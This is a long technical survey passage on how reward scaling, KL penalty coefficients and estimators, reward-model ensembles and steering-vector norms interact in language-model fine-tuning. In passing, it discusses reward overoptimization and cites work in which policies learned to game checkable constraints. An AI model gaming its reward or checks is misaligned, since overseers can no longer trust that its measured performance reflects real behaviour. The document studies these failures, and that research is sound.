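As the policy becomes more consistent on a prompt, σ falls and the penalty weakens. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses this for pass-or-fail rewards, assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum before the code measures σ again. After each round, the odds of success are the reference model's odds times exp(1/(βσ)). Suppose the reference model succeeds half the time and β is 1. With raw rewards, the success rate rises to 73% and stays there. With standardized rewards, it rises over successive rounds to 88%, 96%, 99.3% and then above 99.99%, because each gain lowers σ and so weakens the penalty in the next round.

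Standardizing also evens out how far the policy moves on different prompts. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the optimum's KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1/(2β²) for any success rate p. With raw rewards, the corresponding lower bound is p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is about five times smaller at a 95% success rate than at 50%. These approximations hold only for large β. At β = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the first gives 312 nats, but the exact value is 24.

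In practice, groups are small, and βσ doesn't fully describe the penalty's effect. In groups of eight with a pass-or-fail reward, σ is between 0.33 and 0.5 whenever the responses differ, so a β of 0.04 gives an effective coefficient of 0.013 to 0.02. When all eight responses get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the penalty acts alone, pulling the policy back towards the reference model. On a safety check that the policy passes 95% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups. Averaged over all groups, the effective coefficient is 0.016, nearly twice the 0.009 that βσ predicts for very large groups.

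### Inside the reward or in the loss

RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes. If the code subtracts the penalty from each response's reward and then standardizes the total, it divides both by the same standard deviation, so β is still the number of raw reward points subtracted per unit of KL.

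When the KL penalty is added to the reward before normalization, β cancels if all the rewards in a group tie, as the coefficient of any other small term would. The response closest to the reference model can then get as large an advantage as a correct answer would. The divisor also shrinks toward zero as training approaches the optimum, where r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, so normalization magnifies whatever noise remains.

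A third option is to subtract the KL penalty after standardizing the reward, as Meta did for Llama 2. "KL in the reward" can therefore describe either of two trade-off rates between reward and KL.

| Order of operations | Effective coefficient in raw points | When all rewards on a prompt tie |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize within the group, penalty in the loss | βσ, different for each prompt | Penalty acts alone at its usual strength |
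| Subtract the penalty, then standardize within the group | β | Penalty acts alone and β cancels |
| Standardize with a running or batch-wide σ, then subtract the penalty | βσ, the same for all prompts | Penalty acts alone at its usual strength |
| Subtract the group mean only, penalty in the loss | β | Penalty acts alone at its usual strength |

A batch-wide σ, as in REINFORCE++, still changes during training.

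### Estimators that switch the penalty off

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so the code estimates it from the tokens the policy sampled. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The K1 estimator is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both have the right average value, but training uses their gradients, which can still be wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that GRPO's penalty may follow principles for estimating a value without accounting for the term's role as a loss.

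Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the four combinations of estimator and placement behave very differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. They computed advantages by subtracting a baseline without dividing by a standard deviation, so βσ does not affect the results.

| Estimator and placement | What the average gradient penalizes | Training |
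|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | The difference between two KL gradients | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Roughly KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss is the extreme case of a hidden weight, because the effective coefficient is zero whatever β the developer sets. The gradient of K1 is ∇ log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the term adds only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) confirms this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where the uncorrected estimate enforced no KL penalty at any β. Putting K3 in the reward nearly fails in the same way early in training, because its gradient is the difference between two gradients that are almost equal while the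 policy is near the reference model.

K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its scores for Qwen were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient, but the two versions may also differ in strength. Qwen drifted less from the reference model with K3 in the loss, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), and lower values of β gave better results with both versions. K3 in the loss may therefore have scored lower because its penalty was effectively stronger at the same β. Comparing the two versions at equal drift would separate these explanations.

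The estimators differ most on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.1%, so ρ is 100. If the policy samples that token, K3 in the loss multiplies the token's gradient by β(ρ − 1), which is about 4 at β = 0.04 and exceeds the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that such large multipliers made training unstable, and corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the response was sampled. With this correction, the multiplier at the first update on a batch is β log ρ, or about 0.18. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions another remedy, the K2 estimator ½(log ρ)², whose gradient in the loss also grows only with log ρ.

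### Sums and averages over tokens

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in RLHF, the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is applied at every token. The total penalty therefore grows with length. Suppose the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference model's by 0.01 nats per token. The total difference is 1 nat for a 100-token refusal and 40 nats for a 4,000-token solution. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 points for the refusal and 2 points for the solution, which is twice the reward a correct answer might receive.

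This matches the KL objective, since the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over tokens. If the code averages over tokens instead, the penalty is 0.0005 points for both responses, because averaging divides β by the response's length, as in length-normalized DPO.

GRPO's loss averages the reward term and the KL penalty together over a response's T tokens. Both terms get the same factor of 1/T, so their relative weight doesn't depend on response length. That can change if separate pieces of code normalize the two terms differently. For example, if the code divides the reward term by a fixed length of 5,000 but averages the penalty over each response, the effective KL coefficient is β · 5,000/T, which is 50β for a 100-token refusal and 1.25β for a 4,000-token solution.

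The ratio can also change within a response. When PPO-style clipping stops a token's reward term from contributing, the penalty on that token remains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* removes the reward term from whole responses that have negative advantages and that the current policy has become much less likely to write, but its formula keeps the penalty on them.

### Coefficients that aim at a target

A developer can set a target for the policy's KL drift and let a controller adjust β, instead of choosing β directly. OpenAI's 2019 experiments on fine-tuning from human preferences did this. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error between the measured KL and the target, caps it at 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of that percentage. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 12, β rises by 2%.

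Such a controller compensates for the reward's scale. If the rewards become ten times as large, β rises about tenfold to bring the drift back to its target. At 2% per batch, this takes about 116 batches, during which the penalty is too weak. The controller regulates only average drift. Under GRPO, the penalty still has a different effective coefficient on each prompt, so the policy can drift far on some prompts and hardly at all on others while the average stays on target. Because drift is summed over tokens, a target that suits short chat responses is much stricter for long solutions.

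### Early evidence on the penalty's strength

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether the KL penalty improves the trade-off between reward and drift. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained the policy against a smaller model that imitated it. At any given amount of drift, a stronger penalty raised the smaller model's score but not the gold score. A larger β therefore stopped improvement sooner, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings, and they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

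They also rescaled the reward models' scores after the experiments, arguing that scale probably has no effect on reinforcement learning because Adam cancels it. That argument holds for the runs without a KL penalty. In the runs with one, the scale of the scores affects their weight relative to the penalty, so the reported values of β apply only to the original scores.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested normalization and penalties on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement in the responses. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not change this pattern. Standardizing and clipping them helped for a while, but drift kept increasing. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output gave lasting stability, and with the bonus, a 10%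 change in one threshold made training fail. In a sweep of the KL coefficient, weaker penalties consistently gave higher rewards and more drift.

Zheng and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and called the penalty critical, whereas Anthropic had used 0.001 and found no significant effect. PPO-max, the final recipe from Zheng and colleagues, standardizes and clips the reward before subtracting the penalty, so its coefficient is in standard deviations of the reward. If Anthropic's coefficient was in raw reward points, the two penalties would be equally strong only if the raw scores had a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference in units alone therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the fifty-fold difference in coefficients might.

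### Recipes with a weak penalty or none

Many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO's developers dropped it to allow more exploration and save memory, and that the Prime-RL library seems to have removed its KL loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Its advantages subtract the group mean without dividing by σ, so each β is measured in raw reward points per unit of KL. The domains also use different kinds of reward, including rule-based checks for reasoning and a model that applies written rubrics for general tasks, so even equal coefficients would not constrain the domains equally.

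Shah and colleagues' results mostly support weak penalties. Performance fell as β rose, and training without a penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The exception was asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses generated by its older versions. In that setting, a β of 0.005 stabilized runs that were unstable without it, though Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap.

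These experiments reward answers that a program can check. A penalty matters more when the policy can exploit the reward, which can happen even with checkable rewards. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models trained to satisfy checkable constraints, with only a weak penalty, learned to game them. The mathematics results also don't show what happens to refusals when a developer removes the penalty from a mixed batch. The reference model's safety training may have been protecting behaviour that no reward measures.

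### Mixed-in supervised losses

Developers sometimes add a language-modelling loss during reinforcement learning to help the model keep its earlier skills. If L is the log-likelihood of pretraining text and γ is its coefficient, the objective is E[r] − β KL + γL. By the same algebra as before, if the code divides the rewards by σ but doesn't rescale L, the effective coefficient is γσ in raw reward points.

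OpenAI reported a pretraining coefficient of γ = 27.8 for InstructGPT. The weight this gives pretraining relative to the reward depends on how the code reduces each term, so the large coefficient alone does not show that pretraining mattered far more. For passages of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 27.8 on the average log-likelihood per token equals 0.0278 on the sum, while 27.8 on the sum equals 27,800 on the average. If the code also sums over examples, sampling eight times as many pretraining passages multiplies the pretraining weight by eight. The balance also depends on how the code reduces the reward term and on the scale of the advantages.

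Zheng and colleagues add the same kind of pretraining term to PPO-max. In their tests, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese, and mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller. They leave the detailed settings to their released code, which also contains how the losses are summed or averaged, a detail that the coefficient alone doesn't specify.

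Their reward model's loss also has an auxiliary term, the log-likelihood of the preferred response, with a coefficient of 1. If this term averages 1 nat per token, a 200-token response adds 200 to the loss when the code sums over tokens and 1 when it averages, while the ranking loss starts at only 0.69. Loss values don't measure gradients directly, but summing also makes this term's gradient 200 times larger than averaging does.

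### Copying β from another paper

A published β is safe to copy only along with nearly all the settings that determine its scale. The table starts from GRPO with β = 0.04, the KL penalty in the loss, and a reward of 1 point for a right answer. It shows the β that would give the same exchange rate between reward and KL in other set-ups, assuming the policy is still close to the reference model. The values of σ are for the 1-point reward.

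| Set-up | Prompts with σ = 0.5 | Prompts with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right answer worth 10 points | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No division by σ, right answer worth 1 point | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| No division by σ, right answer worth 10 points | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| No division, 1 point, penalty averaged over 1,000 tokens and subtracted from the reward | 20 | 4 |

The equivalent values range from 0.004 to 20, and except in the first row they differ between the two kinds of prompt, so no single β reproduces GRPO's penalty once the division by σ is removed. For a copied coefficient to have the same effect, a developer would have to match the reward's scale, the divisor, the placement and estimator of the penalty, the reduction over tokens and the reference model. The prompts, response lengths and group size also matter. Even with identical code, a stronger model changes the penalty's weight relative to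 the reward, because its success rates give different values of σ.

Matching the drift is more practical. The developer can sweep β starting from the published value, measure the summed KL on a fixed set of prompts, and choose the β that reproduces the original run's drift at a similar reward. This works only when both runs use the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, so equal drift under two methods doesn't mean the policies have changed equally.

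## Averages, minimums and penalties in reward ensembles

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit a flawed reward model, but it also limits real improvement. Another defence is to train several reward models for the same goal and combine their scores, which is called a reward ensemble. The hope is that the models make different mistakes, so a bad response that one overrates will get a low score from the others.

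Reward models disagree even when they are about equally accurate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. When two of these reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 40% of the time. Arbitrary zero points and scales cannot explain this, because they don't change which response a single model ranks first, but they can change which response wins once a developer combines the scores.

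### One pair of responses under three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models' scores. The mean weights every member's score equally, so one badly inflated score can still raise the result. The minimum uses only the lowest score, which protects against overrating as long as at least one member scores the response correctly. The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the members' scores from their mean, which penalizes responses that the members disagree about.

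Suppose model 1 scores responses x and y as 2 and 1, and model 2 scores them as 1 and 3. The table uses λ = 0.5, and each cell gives the totals for x and y, followed by the winner.

| Change to the scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 2.0: y | 1, 1: tie | 1.38, 1.50: y |
| Add 2 to model 2 | 2.5, 3.0: y | 2, 1: x | 2.38, 1.00: x |
| Subtract 2 from model 2 | 0.5, 1.0: y | −1, 1: y | −0.63, 1.00: y |
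| Triple model 1 | 3.5, 3.0: x | 1, 3: y | 0.38, 3.00: y |
| Double both models | 3.0, 4.0: y | 2, 2: tie | 2.50, 2.00: x |

Model 1 scores x above y and model 2 scores y above x in every row, yet the option each rule selects changes somewhere in the table. Offsets don't affect which option has the higher mean, but the model with the widest spread determines it. The minimum compares one model's score directly with another's, so the models must share a zero point as well as a scale.

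Of the three rules, only the variance penalty can rank responses differently when all the scores double. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c², so mean − λ · variance becomes c(mean − cλ · variance). Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, which avoids this problem because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

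### How an offset acts as a weight

Under the variance penalty, an offset also changes how much each member counts. If an ensemble has J members and member m gives a response the score rₘ, a small increase in rₘ changes the total at the rate

(1/J) · (1 − 2λ(rₘ − mean))

A member that scores a response above the ensemble's average therefore has less influence on the response's total. Suppose two members would give a response the same score, except that member 2's score has an offset of 2 points added. Member 2 is then 1 point above the average and member 1 is 1 point below it. With λ = 0.5, member 2's weight is 0 and member 1's is 1, instead of one half each. With a larger offset, member 2's weight is negative, so a higher score from member 2 lowers the response's total.

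A soft minimum behaves more smoothly. It combines the scores as

−(1/k) · ln((1/J) Σ e^(−k rₘ))

where a k near zero gives the mean and a very large k gives the minimum. Each member's weight is proportional to e^(−k rₘ), so adding c to a member's scores multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by e^(−kc). With k = 1, an offset of 2 points cuts a member's relative weight to 14% of what it was.

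Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three earlier rules from the soft minimum. The mean and the minimum are its limits. The variance penalty with λ = k/2 approximates it, and matches it exactly if the reward uncertainty is normally distributed. The approximation can fail badly when members disagree. For example, scores of 1 and 7 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 9, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is −0.5, which is lower than either member's score, whereas the soft minimum never falls below the lowest score.

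Hahami and colleagues also suggest a default of λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient. This gives λ the right units, but the penalty can be very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would give λ = 50 under this formula, but they set λ to 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, a member's weight turns negative once its score is more than 0.01 points above the average. Hahami and colleagues tie the two coefficients together for simplicity and say they need not be equal.

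### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The seed set the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement by labelling the comparisons and scoring the final responses from the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

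In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually selected worse responses as n grew, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Even so, the final selections beat those of single models at similar rates: 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

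The gap was wider in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on single models 56.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the variance penalty. With the 44-million-parameter models, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization under the minimum or the variance penalty. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

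Coste and colleagues don't describe centring or rescaling the members' scores. *llm optimization*, the guide to their code, lists the combination rule and λ as settings but no normalization, although the code could still include some. Coste and colleagues varied λ and found that most reasonable values worked. In best-of-n sampling, varying λ also tests the effect of rescaling all the scores together, because multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the ranking of responses as multiplying λ by c. It doesn't test the effect of differences in offset or scale between members.

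Training on comparisons does not determine the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum of uncorrected scores "meaningless". To fix the zero point, they added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. Since the sum is twice the pair's average score, the penalty pulls that average towards zero regardless of the gap between the scores. It does not fix their scale.

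Their ensembles also had five members. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of n responses above an ordinary response from the starting model. Its ensembles combine members from different pretraining runs, and n is 64 for summaries and 32 for helpfulness.

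| Rule | Summaries, 220M members | Summaries, 3B members | Helpfulness, 3B members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The choice of rule for combining rewards changes the result by at most 2.4 points. The mean's win rate on summaries was 87.3% with 3-billion-parameter members that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with more varied members, a gain of 2.7 points.

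The minimum did better relative to the mean in the study by Coste and colleagues than in the other study, even though Coste and colleagues describe no correction for offsets. We would expect the opposite if offsets were the minimum's main weakness. However, the studies also differ in their models, label noise and source of judgements, so this comparison provides little evidence about offsets. Neither study ran the same ensemble with and without centring, or with and without rescaling.

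### Errors that all members share

No choice of rule or scale corrects an error that every member makes. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the helpfulness responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' study were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length. The members scored responses similarly, so the disagreement between them was a weak signal of these errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as members are added to an ensemble with a shared bias, the policy converges to the one that the biased average favours.

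Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent members.

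A mismatch in scale can do less damage. Suppose five equally good members have independent errors, but one member's scores are three times as spread out as the others'. The quality signal in their sum is 7 times that of an ordinary member, and the error variance is 13 times as large. The mean is then about as accurate as the mean of 3.8 properly scaled members (7²/13). Developers who average similar models may therefore gain more from making the members' errors less alike than from matching their scales exactly.

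### A soft minimum across different goals

The same rules can combine rewards for different goals, though a low score then means the response failed at one of the goals, rather than that the members disagree about its quality. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses a soft minimum so that fluency can't make up for missing essential information in a medical answer. It standardizes each reward within the group, as GDPO does, but replaces the average with the soft minimum. Standardizing removes the offsets and gives k a consistent unit.

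For a response with standardized scores of 1 and −1 on two rewards, GDPO's average is 0. With k = 0.5, the soft minimum is −0.24 and gives the lower score 73% of the weight. With k = 2, it is −0.66 and gives the lower score 98%.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each response against 5 to 17 pass-or-fail criteria. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. The table gives average scores over five runs on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, at the best checkpoint and after the last step.

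| Rule | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted raw sum, then standardize | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

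The soft minimum's clearest advantage is that its scores fall less by the end of training. But Montero and colleagues chose its k schedule using 7-billion-parameter runs on the same benchmark, and single runs with other schedules gave erratic results. Starting k at 1 instead of 0.5 lowered the final score from 0.204 to 0. On tool calling, which used only two rewards, the soft minimum and GDPO had almost the same accuracy.

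Hidden weighting may also explain part of the gain. The criteria had priority weights, such as 1 for essential items and 0.3 for optional ones, but the code applied them before standardizing, which cancelled them, so the GDPO baseline treated essential and optional items alike. In a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model with the weights applied after standardizing, GDPO's final score was 0.213, compared with 0.026 when the weights cancelled and 0.204 for the soft minimum without effective weights. One run per setting can't establish the size of the effect, but the comparison needs repeating with the weights applied after standardizing.

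Standardizing also changes which criterion the soft minimum weights most. If 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails gets a standardized score of −3.9. If only one response meets a criterion, each of the 15 that fail gets −0.26. With k = 2, a response that fails both gets about 1,400 times as much weight on the first criterion as on the second. The soft minimum therefore puts more weight on rare failures, even if the policy fails another criterion far more often.

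An unreliable judge can also receive extra weight. When Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the labels on one criterion, its weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the minimum but only 1.2 times under the soft minimum. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores.

### When members have similar scales

The argument that an ordinary ensemble doesn't need normalization is much weaker for the minimum than for the mean. The argument is that members with the same base model, data and loss should learn similar scales. Coste and colleagues provide some support for this. They report only minor variation in validation loss among their 44-million-parameter models, and that loss depends on the size of the score gaps. But it doesn't depend on offsets, so similar losses aren't evidence of similar offsets.

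Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same settings and number of epochs, and found that their scores for one response about Superman's creators varied widely. They present this as evidence that reward models are unreliable. But a score for a single response includes an arbitrary offset, so the ten models could disagree about its score and still rank it the same way against every alternative. It would be better evidence of unreliability if the models also disagreed about the difference between two responses' scores.

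The reply also fails for scale when the ensemble's members differ in base model, training data or loss. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization task, average accuracy was 65.8% for the 220-million-parameter reward models and 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter ones. If both were well calibrated and every comparison were equally hard, their score gaps would be about 0.65 for the smaller models and 0.92 for the larger ones. Averaging a smaller and a larger model's scores would then give the larger one about 40% more weight. A developer might want that because the larger model is more accurate, but a loss that exaggerates the gaps would also increase a model's weight without improving its accuracy.

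Recent methods often normalize scores as a precaution. *DARC* (2026) standardizes each scorer's outputs within a prompt before combining them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each member's implicit reward on each prompt before taking the minimum. Normalizing over a whole dataset isn't enough for a minimum or a variance penalty because members can still have different offsets on each prompt, as Afrin and Shihab point out.

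Direct evidence on scaling the members of an ensemble is much thinner than the evidence on normalizing rewards during policy training. None of these studies compares the same ensemble with raw and normalized scores, and the indirect evidence is mixed:

- *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) combined reward models trained on substantially different data and found that the combination methods performed similarly.
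- *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that changing the members' weights, which in a mean amounts to rescaling their scores, significantly affected results.
- *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested a relative of Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty and reported better policies, but it used single reward models rather than ensembles.

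Best-of-n sampling would allow a direct test without further training. Coste and colleagues have released thousands of responses already scored by their 7-billion-parameter judge. A researcher could score these responses with one ensemble, choose the best using raw, centred and standardized scores in turn, and compare the judge's scores for the three sets.

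## The magnitude of steering vectors

Developers can also change a model's behaviour after training by adding steering vectors to its activations while it runs. To get several traits at once, they add several vectors, and the length of each vector acts as a weight, much as the spread of a reward does during training.

### How a vector becomes a push

A common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They used multiple-choice questions where one answer shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other doesn't. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded its activation at that letter. The activation is a list of several thousand numbers that holds the model's working state for one token, and each layer reads it and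 adds something to it. The steering vector v is the average difference between the two activations over N questions, all taken at the same layer:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the trait and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other answer. To steer the model, the code adds αv to the activation h at every token after the user's prompt. A positive coefficient α is meant to strengthen the trait and a negative one to weaken it.

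This push has a length of |α| · ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the norm, or length, of v. Its influence depends on how that length compares with the activation's own norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength of a push as

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

with ‖h‖ averaged over unsteered activations at that layer. A push of length 5 has a relative strength of 0.5 if the activations have a norm of 10, and 0.05 if they have a norm of 100. If the push is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by 27° in the first case and by 3° in the second.

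### One coefficient, many strengths

The norms of steering vectors differ greatly between models and layers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, scaled their vectors to length 1 and set the coefficient to twice the average norm of the original vectors at that layer. The coefficients were 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 4 and 8 at the same layers for Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 20, a steering vector of length 8 is therefore twice as long as Llama's average vector but about a quarter as long as Qwen's.

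The activations' norms also vary. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that they grow with model size, although researchers usually report coefficients without adjusting for this. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norms at the last token of each prompt were fairly uniform at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied widely at most layers of Gemma. A push of fixed size can therefore be strong on one Gemma prompt and weak on another. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this by scaling each push to a fraction of the norm of the token's activation.

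Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, kept CAA's coefficient fixed and varied the layer of Llama-3.1-8B where they injected the steering vector. The average score for the two intended traits, humour and sycophancy, was 0.7 out of 10 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16. But at layer 16, coherence fell to 50 out of 100 and much of the text was gibberish.

Steering at the same relative strength has a larger effect at some layers than at others. Raj steered one behaviour at a time with η fixed at 0.20 and measured the effect on six others. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths he tested.

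Even at one layer, the effect of steering isn't proportional to the coefficient. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as the coefficient rises, so doubling the coefficient can change the probability a lot in the middle of the curve and almost not at all near the ends. Another limitation of CAA, according to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is that it adds the same vector however much of the trait the model already shows.

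### Adding several vectors

To steer for K traits at one layer, the simplest method adds all the pushes to the activation:

h + α₁v₁ + … + α_K v_K

Suppose two steering vectors are perpendicular, with norms of 2 and 10, and both coefficients are 1. Their sum has a norm of √(4 + 100), or about 10.2. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the first vector and 0.98 with the second. These values match the correlations for rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, because perpendicular vectors combine in the same way as uncorrelated rewards.

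Ghasemi and colleagues found smaller but still substantial imbalances in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was smaller deeper in the model, at 1.4 for layer 14 and 1.6 for layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. Injecting the vectors at a different layer can therefore change which trait dominates, even if the developer keeps every coefficient the same.

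Real vectors also overlap. At layer 14 of the same model, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone. Adding two vectors of length 1 moves the activation along each of them by 1 plus their cosine similarity. The concise and expert vectors therefore partly cancel and move the activation by only 0.55 along each, while the casual and empathetic vectors reinforce each other and move it by 1.46.

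When two steering vectors with negative cosine similarity are added, a large enough difference in norm can reverse the effect of the shorter one. If the second vector is 2.8 times as long as the first and their cosine similarity is −0.45, the movement along the first is 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26 times that vector's length. The sum therefore pushes the activation away from the first trait even though the first vector's coefficient is positive. Similarly, a reward with a nominal weight of 1 can fall if its covariance share is negative.

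In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) show that related traits can interfere strongly with each other. They wanted a model suited to therapy that was warm but not sycophantic. The unsteered model scored 61.5 for warmth, and adding the warmth vector raised this to 66.0. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered warmth to 26.5, and adding the warmth vector as well raised it only to 30.0.

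Cosine similarity predicts such side effects only weakly. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between two vectors' cosine similarity and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When he compared absolute values, the correlation was 0.04.

### How the next normalization layer dilutes a push

Perpendicular vectors can interfere too, because the model normalizes its activations. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a normalization layer rescales the activation to a fixed length. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes this as mapping the activation onto a sphere, after which the layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The block's input therefore depends on how long each component is relative to the whole activation.

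Suppose the original activation has a norm of 10, and the two vectors from the earlier example, with norms of 2 and 10, are perpendicular to it and to each other. The table gives each component's length divided by the total, before the learned constants are applied.

| Added to the activation | Total norm | First vector | Second vector | Original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector only | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.98 |
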